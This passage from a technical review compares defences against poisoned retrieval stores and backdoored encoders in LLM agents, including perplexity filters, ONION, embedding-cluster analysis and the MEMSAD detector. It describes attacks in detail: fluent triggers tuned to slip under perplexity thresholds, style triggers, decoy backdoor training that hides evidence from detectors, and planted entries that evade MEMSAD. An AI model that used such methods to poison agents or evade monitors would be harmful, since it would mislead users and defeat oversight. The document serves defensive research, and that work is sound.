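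Cheng and colleagues compared several filters on PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants documents without a trigger. These are their results on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

| Filter | Planted texts caught | Genuine texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 59.3% | 69.7% |
| Perplexity of separate windows | 70.8% | 20.4% |
| Cheng and colleagues' full system | 96.2% | 2.8% |

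In the tests by Cheng's team, whole-text perplexity did worse than guessing, since it flagged a larger share of genuine texts than of planted ones. Qian's measurements suggest the opposite. PoisonedRAG documents had an average perplexity of 412.6, so a threshold of 50 should easily separate them from genuine passages. Qian rebuilt the attack with one planted document per question, while Cheng's team planted five, so the two studies probably tested rather different texts under the name PoisonedRAG.

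The 96.2% also overstates what the two-part comparison can do alone, because the full system includes a second check that looks for texts unusually similar to the query. Cheng and colleagues added this check because they accept that perplexity can miss poisoned text written to look natural.

The two-part comparison might still suit some store backdoors. In Wang and colleagues' tests on agent memory, a strict perplexity filter stopped AgentPoison's optimised triggers when they appeared next to unrelated malicious content. The comparison might also detect a sharp change between the trigger and that content, but this is a guess, since PoisonedRAG is a different kind of attack.

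### The perplexity test on AgentPoison

In 2024, Chen and colleagues put a whole-text perplexity filter in front of two of their agents. They compared AgentPoison's optimised, fluent triggers with BadChain's readable, unoptimised phrases and with triggers from GCG, an optimiser from jailbreak research. GCG has no fluency term and searched only for triggers that would produce the target action. Its triggers mixed code fragments, names and stray punctuation. The table shows end-to-end success rates.

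| Trigger | Driving, no filter | Driving, with filter | Question answering, no filter | Question answering, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 37.8% | 4.6% | 38.4% | 24.0% |
| BadChain | 44.0% | 43.0% | 52.9% | 42.0% |
| AgentPoison | 56.8% | 47.2% | 58.6% | 61.2% |

On the driving agent, the filter removed about 88% of GCG's successes and 17% of AgentPoison's. The unfiltered results used here come from GPT-3.5 and one type of encoder, but Chen and colleagues do not say which model and encoder produced the filtered results. This matters little for driving, because the filter removes 88% or 89% of GCG's successes and 14% to 21% of AgentPoison's whichever of their four combinations of model and encoder is the baseline.

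The question-answering results are harder to interpret. AgentPoison appears to do slightly better with the filter in place. A filter cannot cause this, so the two figures must differ by chance or because they come from different combinations of model and encoder. GCG's remaining 24% may not be due to its trigger, because this agent often gave wrong answers without any attack.

BadChain lost only one point on the driving agent because its phrases, though odd, are grammatical English. The filter separated readable text from gibberish about equally well whether or not anyone had optimised the readable text.

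### Triggers chosen for low perplexity

An experiment on robot-control models gives more detail about ONION. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted weight backdoors in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each of four short opening phrases makes the robot fail in a particular way, such as closing its gripper before it reaches the object. In one attacked model, the phrases produced the intended failure in 87% to 99% of simulated runs.

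For TrapVLA, GPT-5.4 wrote candidate trigger phrases to suit each instruction. A second language model computed the perplexity of the instruction with each phrase attached, and the researchers kept the phrases that gave the lowest perplexity. The search could optimise only for fluency because training would teach the robot's model to react to almost any wording. AgentPoison has less freedom, since its wording must also move a query to an unusual part of the embedding space. A filter that misses TrapVLA's phrases could therefore still catch some retrieval triggers.

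The phrases hardly changed the perplexity of the instructions. In one set of tasks, the average rose from 22.1 to between 23.7 and 28.1, depending on the phrase. In another set, the clean instructions averaged 42.1, and one of the phrases lowered the average to 38.2. A single threshold loose enough to accept the second set's clean instructions would let through nearly all the triggered instructions in the first.

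Liu and colleagues then ran ONION on 37 clean and 148 triggered instructions. They counted a trigger as detected if ONION removed at least one of its words.

| ONION threshold | Triggers detected | Clean instructions altered |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 56.8% | 94.6% |
| −2 | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| 0 (default) | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 48.6% |

At the default threshold, ONION detected 4 of the 148 triggers. Lowering the threshold to −5 makes it delete words even when the deletion raises perplexity slightly. It then detected 84 triggers, but it also altered 35 of the 37 clean instructions and deleted words from the actual task in nearly every triggered one. Deleting the name of the object a robot should pick up, for example, leaves the robot not much safer than a backdoored one.

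The results also varied between phrases. At a threshold of −5, ONION detected two of them in 36 of 37 instructions and another in none. An attacker who tests several phrases against the filter can keep the one it never catches.

ONION never removed an entire trigger at any threshold, and removing part of one may not be enough to stop the attack. When Liu and colleagues replaced one word of each phrase with a synonym, the attack's success fell by at most 1.6 points for any phrase. Deleting a word is a bigger change than replacing it, but the robot's model had clearly learned to respond to more than one exact string.

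Much of the damage to clean instructions comes from ONION's default threshold of zero, at which it deletes any word whose removal makes the text even slightly more predictable. Ordinary sentences contain many such words.

### Writing styles as triggers

ONION does far less harm with a better threshold. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimated the threshold from clean text. ONION then flagged only 1.5% to 3% of clean messages, but it still missed most of the paper's triggers.

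BadStyle, an attack by Wei and colleagues, uses a writing style as the trigger. A language model rewrites a message in one of six styles, including biblical English, legal language and step-by-step explanation, while keeping its meaning. The victim is a company that uses a backdoored model to help with customer support. When a ticket contains text in the chosen style, the model adds the attacker's message, such as a link, to its reply. Wei and colleagues compared the six styles with two fixed, hand-written triggers, a rare word and a complete sentence. The ranges below cover two datasets and two scoring models.

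| Trigger in the text | Texts flagged by ONION |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5%–3.0% |
| Rare word | 78.5%–83.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 8.0%–10.0% |
| One of six writing styles | 0.0%–11.0% |

ONION was designed to catch rare-word triggers, and it still does that well. A human reader would probably notice that the fixed sentence had nothing to do with the message around it, but ONION caught it in at most one text in ten, because each word fits within the sentence.

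A style trigger is spread over the whole text, so an odd-word filter such as ONION has no single word to delete. ONION never flagged the biblical style, which set off a fine-tuned backdoor in at least 97% of support tickets on all four models tested.

Whole-text perplexity did not reveal the styles either, and some styled texts scored lower than the originals. On a set of general instructions, the step-by-step style averaged 10.75 under Llama 3.1, compared with 19.12 for clean text. Rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers had much higher averages, and Wei and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter would remove most of them. Because they compared averages, the share that a particular threshold would catch is uncertain.

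A text can have low perplexity and still stand out to a human reader. A support worker would surely notice a complaint about a late parcel written in the language of the King James Bible, even though a language model can predict it easily. Legal or informal writing would not raise the same suspicion. Wei and colleagues' results are also of little use for judging AgentPoison, whose trigger is a short phrase that has to work inside whatever message the attacker sends.

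### Poisoned documents that read too smoothly

A perplexity filter relies on attacks being less fluent than genuine text. Attackers can now write them with language models, which can make them more fluent than genuine text.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, planted poisoned documents that need no trigger. Each one matches a particular question and suggests that the sources conflict, so the model gives a polite, vague answer instead of a useful one. A language model writes each document and revises it over several rounds, using a score for how useful the resulting answer is. This process doesn't limit perplexity. Zhang and colleagues then measured how well perplexity computed with Llama 2 separated these documents from genuine passages.

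| Dataset | Mean perplexity, genuine | Mean perplexity, planted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The perplexity filter was barely better than guessing on Natural Questions. On FiQA it was much worse than guessing, because a randomly chosen genuine text had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen planted one about 80% of the time. A threshold that blocks improbable text would therefore tend to remove genuine financial writing and keep the planted texts.

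On HotpotQA, genuine and planted passages have almost equal mean perplexity, yet the AUROC is 0.760. AUROC depends only on how the passages rank by perplexity. A few genuine passages with very high perplexity can raise the genuine mean while most genuine passages stay below the planted ones.

A defender could reverse the filter and block text that is too fluent, which would raise the AUROC on FiQA from 0.197 to 0.803. On HotpotQA, however, the reversed filter would have an AUROC of 0.240, so the defender would have to know in advance whether the attack text is more or less fluent than the stored passages. Reversing the filter would also remove the best-written genuine passages, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

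The planted documents were unusual in that they were all about equally predictable. On Natural Questions, their perplexities had a standard deviation of 2.1, against 101.1 for genuine passages. A filter could flag passages with perplexities in that narrow band, but many genuine passages probably fall in it too, and an attacker could widen the band by asking the language model for more varied writing.

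### What human readers notice

Qian asked ten people with experience of language-technology research to rate 600 documents in random order. A quarter were genuine, and the rest came from three attacks, none of which uses a trigger in the query. Qian's own attack, SilentRetrieval, optimises a document for retrieval under a perplexity limit. The other two were PoisonedRAG and a 2023 method by Zhong and colleagues that optimises for retrieval without regard for fluency. The study counted a document as flagged if its combined suspicion rating reached 4 out of 5.

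| Documents | Fluency (1–5) | Suspicion (1–5) | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong's method | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The readers easily picked out the clumsy attacks but missed about 85% of Qian's documents. They still flagged twice as many of Qian's documents as genuine ones (22 of 150, against 11). With samples of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual standard for significance. Readers also rated Qian's documents half a point lower for fluency. They may well have some ability to spot these documents, and a larger study could settle the question.

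These annotators knew they were looking for suspicious text and had no other task. Staff who maintain a store of refund cases would probably catch less of it, but they might know that a particular order never existed, which the annotators couldn't check. In a smaller study by Qian, reviewers judged that 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages would survive an editorial check, compared with 12% of Zhong's.

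A language model did no better at detecting fluent triggers. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, their clean and triggered robot instructions and asked whether each had been tampered with. Codex labelled all 185 clean. It saw only the text, and the triggered instructions read like ordinary instructions with ordinary openings.

### The attacker can optimise the same quantity

These filters all measure how improbable a text is to a language model. An attacker can compute the same figure and build it into the search, as AgentPoison does with its coherence term. Qian's attack makes the link to the defender's threshold explicit. The search looks for a document $d$ that maximises

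$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(d)\big)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \text{PPL}(d)-\tau\big)$$

The first term is the similarity between the embeddings of the target question $q$ and the document. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that applies only when the document's perplexity exceeds $\tau$. The attacker can therefore use the defender's threshold as the limit on how improbable the text may be.

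A stricter limit weakens the attack. Qian varied $\tau$ and measured how often the planted document reached the top ten results and how often the model then endorsed the attacker's answer.

| Limit on perplexity | Mean perplexity of planted documents | In the top ten | Attacker's answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

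Lowering the perplexity limit from 80 to 50 reduced the attacker's retrieval success by 3.3 points, and lowering it to 30 reduced it by another 8.3. At a limit of 30, the planted documents were more predictable than the average genuine passage, and the attack still succeeded almost half the time. A defender who enforced that limit would discard a large part of the store, because genuine passages have an average perplexity of 28.4.

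Keeping the scoring model secret helps only a little. Qian's documents had to pass a GPT-2 check during the attack, and a separately written check with the same threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of them. Different language models also tend to assign low probability to the same texts. In a sample of 500 documents, the GPT-2 and Llama 2 rankings had a correlation of 0.84.

An attacker has fewer words to choose in a short trigger than in a hundred-word document. Those few tokens have to change the embedding of the whole query, and the most effective ones may be unnatural. Requiring fluency could therefore make short retrieval triggers less effective than Qian's documents suggest, although the loss was small for AgentPoison's driving trigger.

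Many attackers will not need to optimise perplexity. BadStyle's rewritten messages and the documents in Zhang and colleagues' study were fluent because a language model wrote them.

### What the filters still catch

Perplexity filters remain a good defence against attackers who don't make their triggers fluent. ONION caught about four in five rare-word triggers while flagging no more than 3% of clean texts. Whole-text perplexity stopped most of GCG's attacks on the driving agent. In Qian's tests, a threshold of 50 caught 94.2% of documents from Joint-GCG, an attack that optimises both retrieval and the model's answer but has no fluency limit. Joint-GCG misled the model 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Qian's fluent attack, so a filter that forces attackers to give up Joint-GCG has some value.

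The whole-text check also takes little computation, because it needs only one pass through a small model such as GPT-2, far less than the agent's own reply requires. The two-part comparison takes about the same amount. ONION needs a separate calculation for every word, plus one for the original text, so a 200-word support ticket needs 201 calculations.

A shop using such a filter would need to set separate thresholds for customer messages and stored cases, based on its own clean text, because normal perplexity differs so much between kinds of writing. Any text that fails is worth a closer look, but every text should go through the same further checks because one that passes may still contain a trigger.

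## Where triggered queries and planted texts lie in embedding space

A text's embedding depends on which texts the encoder learned to treat as similar, not on how predictable its words are. A refund request that contains a trigger may therefore have the same perplexity as other requests but an embedding far from theirs.

Almost every attack on a retriever puts planted text close to certain queries in embedding space, so a defender has to determine which ones. In a store backdoor, the planted entry lies close to triggered queries and far from ordinary ones. A poisoned document without a trigger must lie close to ordinary queries because users will send only those.

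### A store with two-number embeddings

Suppose the refund shop's encoder maps each text to an angle on a circle, so the cosine similarity of two texts depends only on the difference between their angles. Ordinary messages about late parcels, broken goods and wrong sizes lie at 0°, 20° and 40°, and the retrieval store has one genuine case at each of those angles. Adding the trigger moves these messages to 100°, 104° and 108°. The attacker's planted entry lies at 104°.

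| Message | Genuine case at 0° | Genuine case at 20° | Genuine case at 40° | Planted entry at 104° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0° | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | −0.24 |
| Ordinary, 20° | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, 40° | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Triggered, 100° | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Triggered, 104° | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.000 |
| Triggered, 108° | −0.31 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.998 |

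An agent that retrieves the three most similar entries ranks the planted entry first for every triggered message and does not retrieve it for any ordinary one. The planted entry's similarity is at least 0.998, after rounding, to every triggered message and at most 0.44 to any ordinary one. The trigger also shrinks the spread of the three messages from 40° to 8°, so one planted entry can match all three.

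Adding more genuine cases would not help the shop, because even among thousands more between 0° and 40°, none would have a similarity above 0.50 to any triggered message. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in a real memory system, where a single planted memory still ranked first for more than 95% of triggered queries after they raised the number of ordinary memories from 1,000 to 7,000. Real encoders may separate the texts less sharply than this example, as in Gowda's *MEMSAD* tests, but the trigger still worked there.

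A poisoned document without a trigger must lie among the genuine cases. To reach the top three for the message at 20°, it must outrank the genuine cases at 0° and 40°, so it must lie less than 20° from the message. A detector that looks for isolated entries would find the entry at 104° but not this document. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, call such a text a "dense inlier". The attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) produces such texts by maximising a passage's similarity to chosen ordinary queries, and Qian's SilentRetrieval does much the same under a perplexity limit.

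The distance between planted texts and ordinary queries also keeps users from noticing a store backdoor. Wang and colleagues compared their attack with MINJA, which plants hand-written texts aimed at particular questions. MINJA's texts overlap with ordinary memories, so ordinary questions retrieve them too. In a plain store, MINJA cut the personal assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions from 0.93 to 0.46, while Wang's optimised trigger left it at 0.90. Chen and colleagues found a smaller drop with Zhong's 2023 method, which lowered the driving agent's accuracy on ordinary queries by 3.7 to 5.2 points. AgentPoison lowered it by at most 0.7 points.

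Like AgentPoison, Wang's attack relies on the distance between triggered and ordinary queries to retrieve its planted text. When Wang and colleagues removed the term that keeps triggered texts away from ordinary ones, the share of triggered queries for which the planted memory ranked first fell from 95% to 33% for the financial agent and from 98% to 78% for the personal assistant.

### How a few words can move a whole query

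AgentPoison's triggers are two to six tokens long, and they have to outweigh everything else in the message. Many encoders compute a vector for each token and average them to get the embedding. If an encoder computed each token's vector separately, the trigger would be too short to outweigh the rest. For example, suppose a message has 20 ordinary tokens with vectors pointing at 20° and five trigger tokens with vectors pointing at 104°, all vectors of equal length. The average points at about 34°, still among the ordinary messages.

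But the token vectors influence one another before they are averaged. The encoder has several attention layers, and each one mixes into every token's vector a weighted sum of information from the other tokens. If the trigger tokens get large weights, their content ends up in all the other vectors. If each of the 20 ordinary vectors becomes a mixture of 30% its own direction and 70% the trigger's, the average now points at about 87°, much nearer to the planted entry than to any genuine case.

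Wang and colleagues looked for this shift in MiniLM, a small public encoder, by comparing the last layer's attention on one query with and without the trigger. Adding the trigger moved attention from the words that carried the question's subject to the trigger tokens.

This is weak evidence for the mechanism because it comes from one query and one layer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer cannot describe the whole computation. A stronger test would block attention to the trigger and check whether the embedding returned to its usual position.

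Their measurements of the result are more reliable. They took 2,000 ordinary memories, made a triggered version of each, and compared the embeddings in pairs. The triggered texts were all very similar to one another. Ordinary texts varied widely, but were still more similar to one another than to triggered texts. A two-dimensional plot of the same embeddings shows a tight cluster of triggered texts separate from a broad cluster of ordinary ones. Such plots can mislead because they discard most of the dimensions, but the pairwise similarities use the full embeddings.

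Chen and colleagues had a retrieval success rate of 79% even with a single-token trigger, though they had planted 32 entries. Wang and colleagues planted one entry in a memory system that rewrites its contents, and found a single-token trigger too weak. A three-token trigger ranked the planted entry first for 98% of queries. Triggers of four or five tokens did worse because the system was more likely to reword them.

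### Screenshots with optimised triggers

*MemVenom*, the attack on web agents that retrieve memories by screenshot, is a second case, with a different kind of encoder. Its trigger is a small image in a fixed part of the page. The attackers plotted the embeddings of triggered screenshots during the search. At first, these screenshots overlapped with ordinary ones or lay close to them. As the search continued, they moved away from both the ordinary screenshots and the stored memories and formed a separate cluster. The attackers then planted the triggered screenshot closest to the cluster's centre, which corresponds to the entry at 104° in the refund example.

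Chen and colleagues' plots show the same pattern for text, with several encoders. In both attacks, the search creates most of the separation, and the starting trigger produces little. A detector that looks for displaced embeddings should therefore be tested on triggers from a finished search, because a hand-picked patch or phrase may barely move the query.

*MemVenom* counts a retrieval as successful if it returns at least one planted item. The success rate was above 90% in 47 of 48 combinations of agent, model and attack goal, and 54% in the other. When the attackers left out the planted screenshot but kept the rest of the malicious memory, the rate was zero. The paper plots the clusters but gives no number for how much they overlap at the end.

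### Encoders with crowded embeddings

In some encoders, even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Their embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, within a narrow cone, and researchers call this anisotropy. To see its effect, add a third number, 2, to every embedding in the refund example. If $\theta$ is the original angle between two texts, their similarity becomes

$$\frac{\cos\theta+4}{5}$$

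The planted entry's best similarity to an ordinary message rises from 0.44 to 0.89, and two texts whose embeddings pointed in opposite directions now score 0.60. The search results keep the same order, so the attack works just as well. But a rule that flags any entry without a neighbour above 0.7 would catch the planted entry in the first version and miss it in the second, so a similarity threshold has to be set separately for each encoder.

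Wang and colleagues measured anisotropy by comparing 5,000 random pairs of texts. The pairs were unexpectedly similar under the encoders ANCE, E5 and Arctic, and less similar under MiniLM and aMPNet. When they tested triggers optimised on one encoder against others, the triggers tended to work better on the more anisotropic encoders.

They suggest that crowded spaces tend to contain hubs, embeddings unusually close to many others, and that this makes it easier to form a tight cluster around the trigger. This is plausible, but the trend is based on a handful of encoders that also differ in design and training. Choosing a less crowded encoder would give little protection against an attacker who knows which one it is. The triggered texts formed their clearly separate cluster in MiniLM, which was among the least crowded encoders.

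### Training the encoder to recognise the trigger

An attacker who supplies the encoder can choose any phrase and train the encoder to place queries containing it near the text they want retrieved, so they don't need to search for special wording.

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, did this with contrastive learning, the usual way to train a retriever. Each training example pairs a query $q$ with the passage $d^+$ that belongs with it, alongside other passages that do not. The loss is

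$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\alpha}}{\sum_{d}e^{s(q,d)/\alpha}}$$

where $s$ is similarity, the sum covers all the candidate passages including $d^+$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. For ordinary queries, $d^+$ is the right passage. For triggered queries, the attacker makes $d^+$ a planted one.

With $\alpha$ = 0.2 and two candidates, a triggered query might have a similarity of 0.2 to the planted passage and 0.6 to the genuine one before training. The fraction is then $e^1/(e^1+e^3)$, or 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. Training changes only the encoder's weights, so the wording of the query and both passages stays the same. If training moves the similarities to 0.8 and 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

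*TrojanRAG* used fixed triggers, either short meaningless tokens for the attacker to type or everyday phrases that innocent users might type. On Natural Questions, the language model Vicuna gave the attacker's exact answer to 90% of queries with the meaningless tokens and 89% with the everyday phrases, compared with 5% when it used a clean retriever. On ordinary questions, it gave exactly correct answers 39% and 44% of the time with the two backdoored retrievers and 42% with the clean one.

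The training also separates the embeddings of different triggers. In a plot, each trigger's queries and planted passages lie in their own direction, roughly at right angles to the others, so one trigger doesn't retrieve another's passages. *TrojanRAG* suggests that a defender could search the database for unusual clusters before using it, but does not test this.

Xu and colleagues did not need planted passages. In one of their attacks, the encoder learned to place any question containing a certain common word next to an existing encyclopedia article about a cathedral. Their agent searches several times for each question, using new search terms each time, but every search also includes the original question and therefore the trigger. The article appeared among the top three results in every search for 99.8% to 100% of triggered questions, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of the searches.

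Before the backdoor training, none of the test questions retrieved that article. Afterwards, 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without an inserted trigger did. A defender who compared the encoder's results with those from a clean copy might notice the same irrelevant article recurring.

### When the encoder is not trustworthy

If the encoder is clean, a planted entry's position is evidence about that entry. A backdoored encoder can place texts wherever it was trained to put them, so there may be no text in a suspicious position, or the text there may be genuine. Deleting the cathedral article would stop that one attack but leave the backdoored encoder in place. In another of Xu and colleagues' attacks, the trigger retrieves irrelevant passages that differ between questions, so there is no single document to notice.

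Retraining did not repair the encoder either. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored encoder further on 27,500 clean examples, and answer quality on HotpotQA with the trigger went from 25.6 to 25.5 on a 100-point scale. It was also 25.5 when they removed the smallest 30% of the weights before retraining.

They then tried seven detectors on 1,000 questions, 30 of which happened to contain the trigger word. One, Spectral Signatures, finds the main direction in which the question embeddings vary and scores each question by how far it lies along that direction. For the attack that returns irrelevant passages, its AUROC was on average 46.5 percentage points from chance, out of a possible 50. The attackers then trained a second, decoy backdoor into the encoder and trained it out again. This reduced the figure to 29.3, while the original attack worked as well as before. Someone who controls the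 encoder can therefore remove part of the evidence from its embeddings.

Two other detectors compare the suspect encoder with a clean copy. They search for an artificial word that moves embeddings a lot in the suspect encoder but little in the clean one, then look for questions containing similar words. Against the same attack, they scored 38 and 40 points from chance before the decoy training and 19 and 22 after it. All these results are for a fixed trigger in a backdoored encoder, so they don't show how well the detectors would find an optimised trigger aimed at a clean encoder.

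### Do triggers work on other encoders?

Many triggers optimised for one encoder also work on others, so a defender can't rely on exposing them by running the same search with a different encoder. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a phrase with an unusual meaning in one encoder is likely to be unusual in another with similar training data. They trained the driving agent's encoders on the agent's own data, which may have made transfer easier, but triggers also transferred between encoders for the other two agents.

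Wang and colleagues found good transfer between many pairs of encoders in a set of eight, and aMPNet was the hardest to transfer to. *MemVenom*'s image triggers also remained partly effective on other image encoders.

Poisoned documents without a trigger also transfer between encoders. Those in *Joint-GCG* (2025) transferred especially well from the BGE encoder to Contriever. In *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), a study of poisoned images, images aimed at one question stayed close to it in other encoders, while images designed to attract every query shifted substantially and worked less well. This suggests that attacks transfer better when the planted content really matches the query than when its position depends on one encoder's peculiarities.

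An optimised trigger probably depends on both the shared phrase and the encoder. The planted entry and the triggered query contain the same phrase, which any encoder will represent to some extent, but whether it outweighs the rest of the message depends on the encoder.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their triggers might transfer less well to systems that combine embeddings with keyword search. This is untested and may be wrong, because keyword search gives most weight to words that few documents contain. An unusual name that appears in both the query and the planted entry could therefore raise the entry's rank. In *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), poisoned passages transferred very well to keyword-based retrievers because they contained important words from the query, although those passages had no trigger.

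### Checking results with a second encoder

Li and colleagues tested a second encoder, E5, but on poisoned documents without a trigger. They planted three passages supporting the same false answer to each question. Contriever retrieved five passages, and E5 then checked them. The check looks for a group of passages that are similar both to one another and to the question, and removes the group with the highest score.

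Without the check, the language model gave the attacker's answer in 57.6% of cases where it received at least one planted passage. Removing the highest-scoring group every time reduced this to 16.7%. But the check also removed passages for about 90% of harmless questions, because genuine passages on the same subject also resemble each other. Accuracy on those questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. Across seven encoders used as checkers, the AUROC for distinguishing poisoned from harmless questions was only 0.66 to 0.74.

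This check would probably do worse against an optimised trigger. Wang's attack needs only one planted memory, and the check never removes a lone passage. When AgentPoison fills all the results with planted entries, the entries are all similar to one another, so no group stands out. Both predictions follow from how the check works, but nobody has tested them.

None of these studies tested a second encoder on optimised fluent triggers, so we can only infer its value against them. If the trigger transfers, both encoders will retrieve the planted entry, and comparing their results will not expose it. The second encoder might still place the entry far from the genuine ones, but so would the first. If the trigger does not transfer, only one encoder will rank the entry highly, and the defender can investigate it.

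A second encoder should help more when the first one has a backdoor. The link between a common word and the cathedral article exists only in the weights that Xu and colleagues trained, so an encoder from another source is unlikely to rank that article highly for an unrelated question. This too is an inference, and it fails if both encoders derive from the same compromised download.

An attacker who expects the comparison can optimise against several encoders at once. *Confundo* (2026) optimised poisoned documents without a trigger against three encoders, and the documents also worked better against other retrievers, including one based on keywords. A short trigger leaves less room to satisfy several encoders. The best second encoder is probably one with different training data and a different design, because the attacker is less likely to have a close substitute for it.

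## Detecting planted entries from their embeddings

A planted entry works only if its embedding lies close to those of the queries the attacker wants to exploit. Gowda built a detector, MEMSAD, that checks for this closeness before an entry reaches the store. It uses only embeddings, so fluent text gains no direct advantage over garbled text. A secret trigger is a bigger problem because the defender has never seen a query that contains it.

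### Comparing a new entry with recent queries

MEMSAD keeps a list $H$ of recent queries and drops the oldest when the list is full. When a new entry $c$ arrives, the detector finds its similarity to the closest query on the list:

$$s(c)=\max_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(c),E(q)\big)$$

The defender first computes this score for a sample of harmless entries and takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. MEMSAD then rejects a new entry if

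$$s(c)>\mu+\kappa\sigma$$

where $\kappa$ sets how far above the mean an entry may score. Gowda's main tests use $\kappa=2$ and a sample of 50 harmless entries.

Suppose harmless entries have a mean score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is then 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.50. MEMSAD rejects an entry that scores 0.78 and accepts one that scores 0.45.

The version used in the experiments averages this maximum with the entry's mean similarity to all the queries on the list. The mean helps catch an entry that is moderately close to many queries.

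The method assumes that harmless entries resemble queries less than planted ones do. That is plausible for Gowda's store of 1,000 synthetic reminders, calendar events, preferences and other notes, because a note is usually worded differently from a question. The assumption fits the refund shop poorly, because each case the shop files contains a customer's message, which was a recent query. Legitimate new cases would therefore score close to 1. Even if the shop left a case's own message out of the comparison, a complaint about a late parcel would still closely resemble other complaints about late parcels.

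### The gradient coupling theorem

An attacker who knows about MEMSAD could adjust a planted entry to lower its score. Gowda's gradient coupling theorem shows that, under certain conditions, this also makes the entry less similar to the query it targets.

Let $q^*$ be the query in $H$ closest to the entry, and let all embeddings have length 1. The retriever would rank the entry for $q^*$ by the similarity $R=E(c)\cdot E(q^*)$. Now take any detector whose score $D$ always rises with $R$, so that $D=g(R)$ for some increasing function $g$. By the chain rule,

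$$\nabla D=g'(R)\,\nabla R,\qquad g'(R)>0$$

A gradient points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The gradients of $D$ and $R$ point the same way, so any small movement of the embedding that lowers $D$ also lowers $R$. With maximum similarity as the score, $D$ and $R$ are equal. If the attacker rotates the embedding from 10° to 30° away from $q^*$, both fall from 0.98 to 0.87.

The theorem also has a converse. If a detector's score does not always rise with similarity, an attacker who can move the embedding freely can, from some starting points, bring it closer to the query and also make it look less suspicious.

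The coupling is weaker for the averaged score. It holds only if the mean similarity does not offset the maximum too strongly, and Gowda reports that this was true for all six encoders tested.

However, a planted entry can lose similarity and still rank first. Suppose the best harmless entry has a similarity of 0.42 to the target query. The attacker can lower the planted entry's similarity from 0.78 to 0.49, which is below the threshold of 0.50, and it still comes first. Gowda therefore guarantees detection only when the planted entry leads the best harmless one by more than $\kappa\sigma$ plus the possible error in the threshold. With a sample of 50, Gowda bounds that error at 0.044, so the lead in this example would have to exceed 0.144, but it is only 0.07.

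### When no earlier query contained the trigger

The proof of the detection guarantee assumes that the victim's query is already in $H$. This is reasonable for a poisoned document aimed at a common question, since somebody has probably asked the question recently. The assumption fails for a secret trigger, because $H$ contains only queries without the trigger when the planted entry arrives. The entry may score 0.45 against the closest of them and pass. When the attacker later sends a query with the trigger, the entry's similarity to it is 0.78, but MEMSAD has already let the entry into the store.

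Gowda's results show this difference. With plain queries on the list, MEMSAD caught none of the planted AgentPoison entries at any setting of $\kappa$ from 1 to 3. With triggered queries on the list, it caught all of them at $\kappa=2$ on all six encoders. The second result applies to a defender who already has examples of the trigger.

The check may still be useful after an attack. If the shop finds one fraudulent refund, it can add that customer's message to the list and score the whole store again, which should reveal any other entries with the same trigger. The shop could also rescan the store every night against the day's queries. This would not stop the first fraudulent refund, but it might stop later ones. Gowda tested the check only when an entry is written, so nobody knows how many false alarms such a rescan would raise.

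These tests used a simplified version of AgentPoison. It starts from what Gowda calls a centroid passage, apparently one near the average of the target queries, and swaps tokens to make the passage more similar to those queries. Gowda doesn't mention the term AgentPoison uses to move triggered texts away from ordinary ones. Gowda also doesn't mention AgentPoison's limit on perplexity, so the optimised trigger in these tests may not have been fluent.

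For a detector that uses only embeddings, the simplified attack's missing distance term matters more than its missing fluency. Chen and colleagues' search puts planted entries far from ordinary queries, so those entries would probably score below most harmless ones with plain queries on the list. Planted entries from the simplified version scored above a random harmless entry 87% of the time even with plain queries, although none crossed the threshold. The full attack might remove or reverse that weak signal.

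### Attacks without a trigger

Gowda also tested two attacks that use no trigger. MINJA gets an agent to save malicious text during ordinary-looking requests, and InjecMEM plants broadly worded entries through a single interaction. The table gives true positive rates for MEMSAD, with plain queries on its list, and for two other checks that run when an entry is written.

| Defence | Simplified AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | False positive rate |
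|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Similarity to 16 fixed probe questions | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Watermark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Combined: reject if any of the three flags the entry | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

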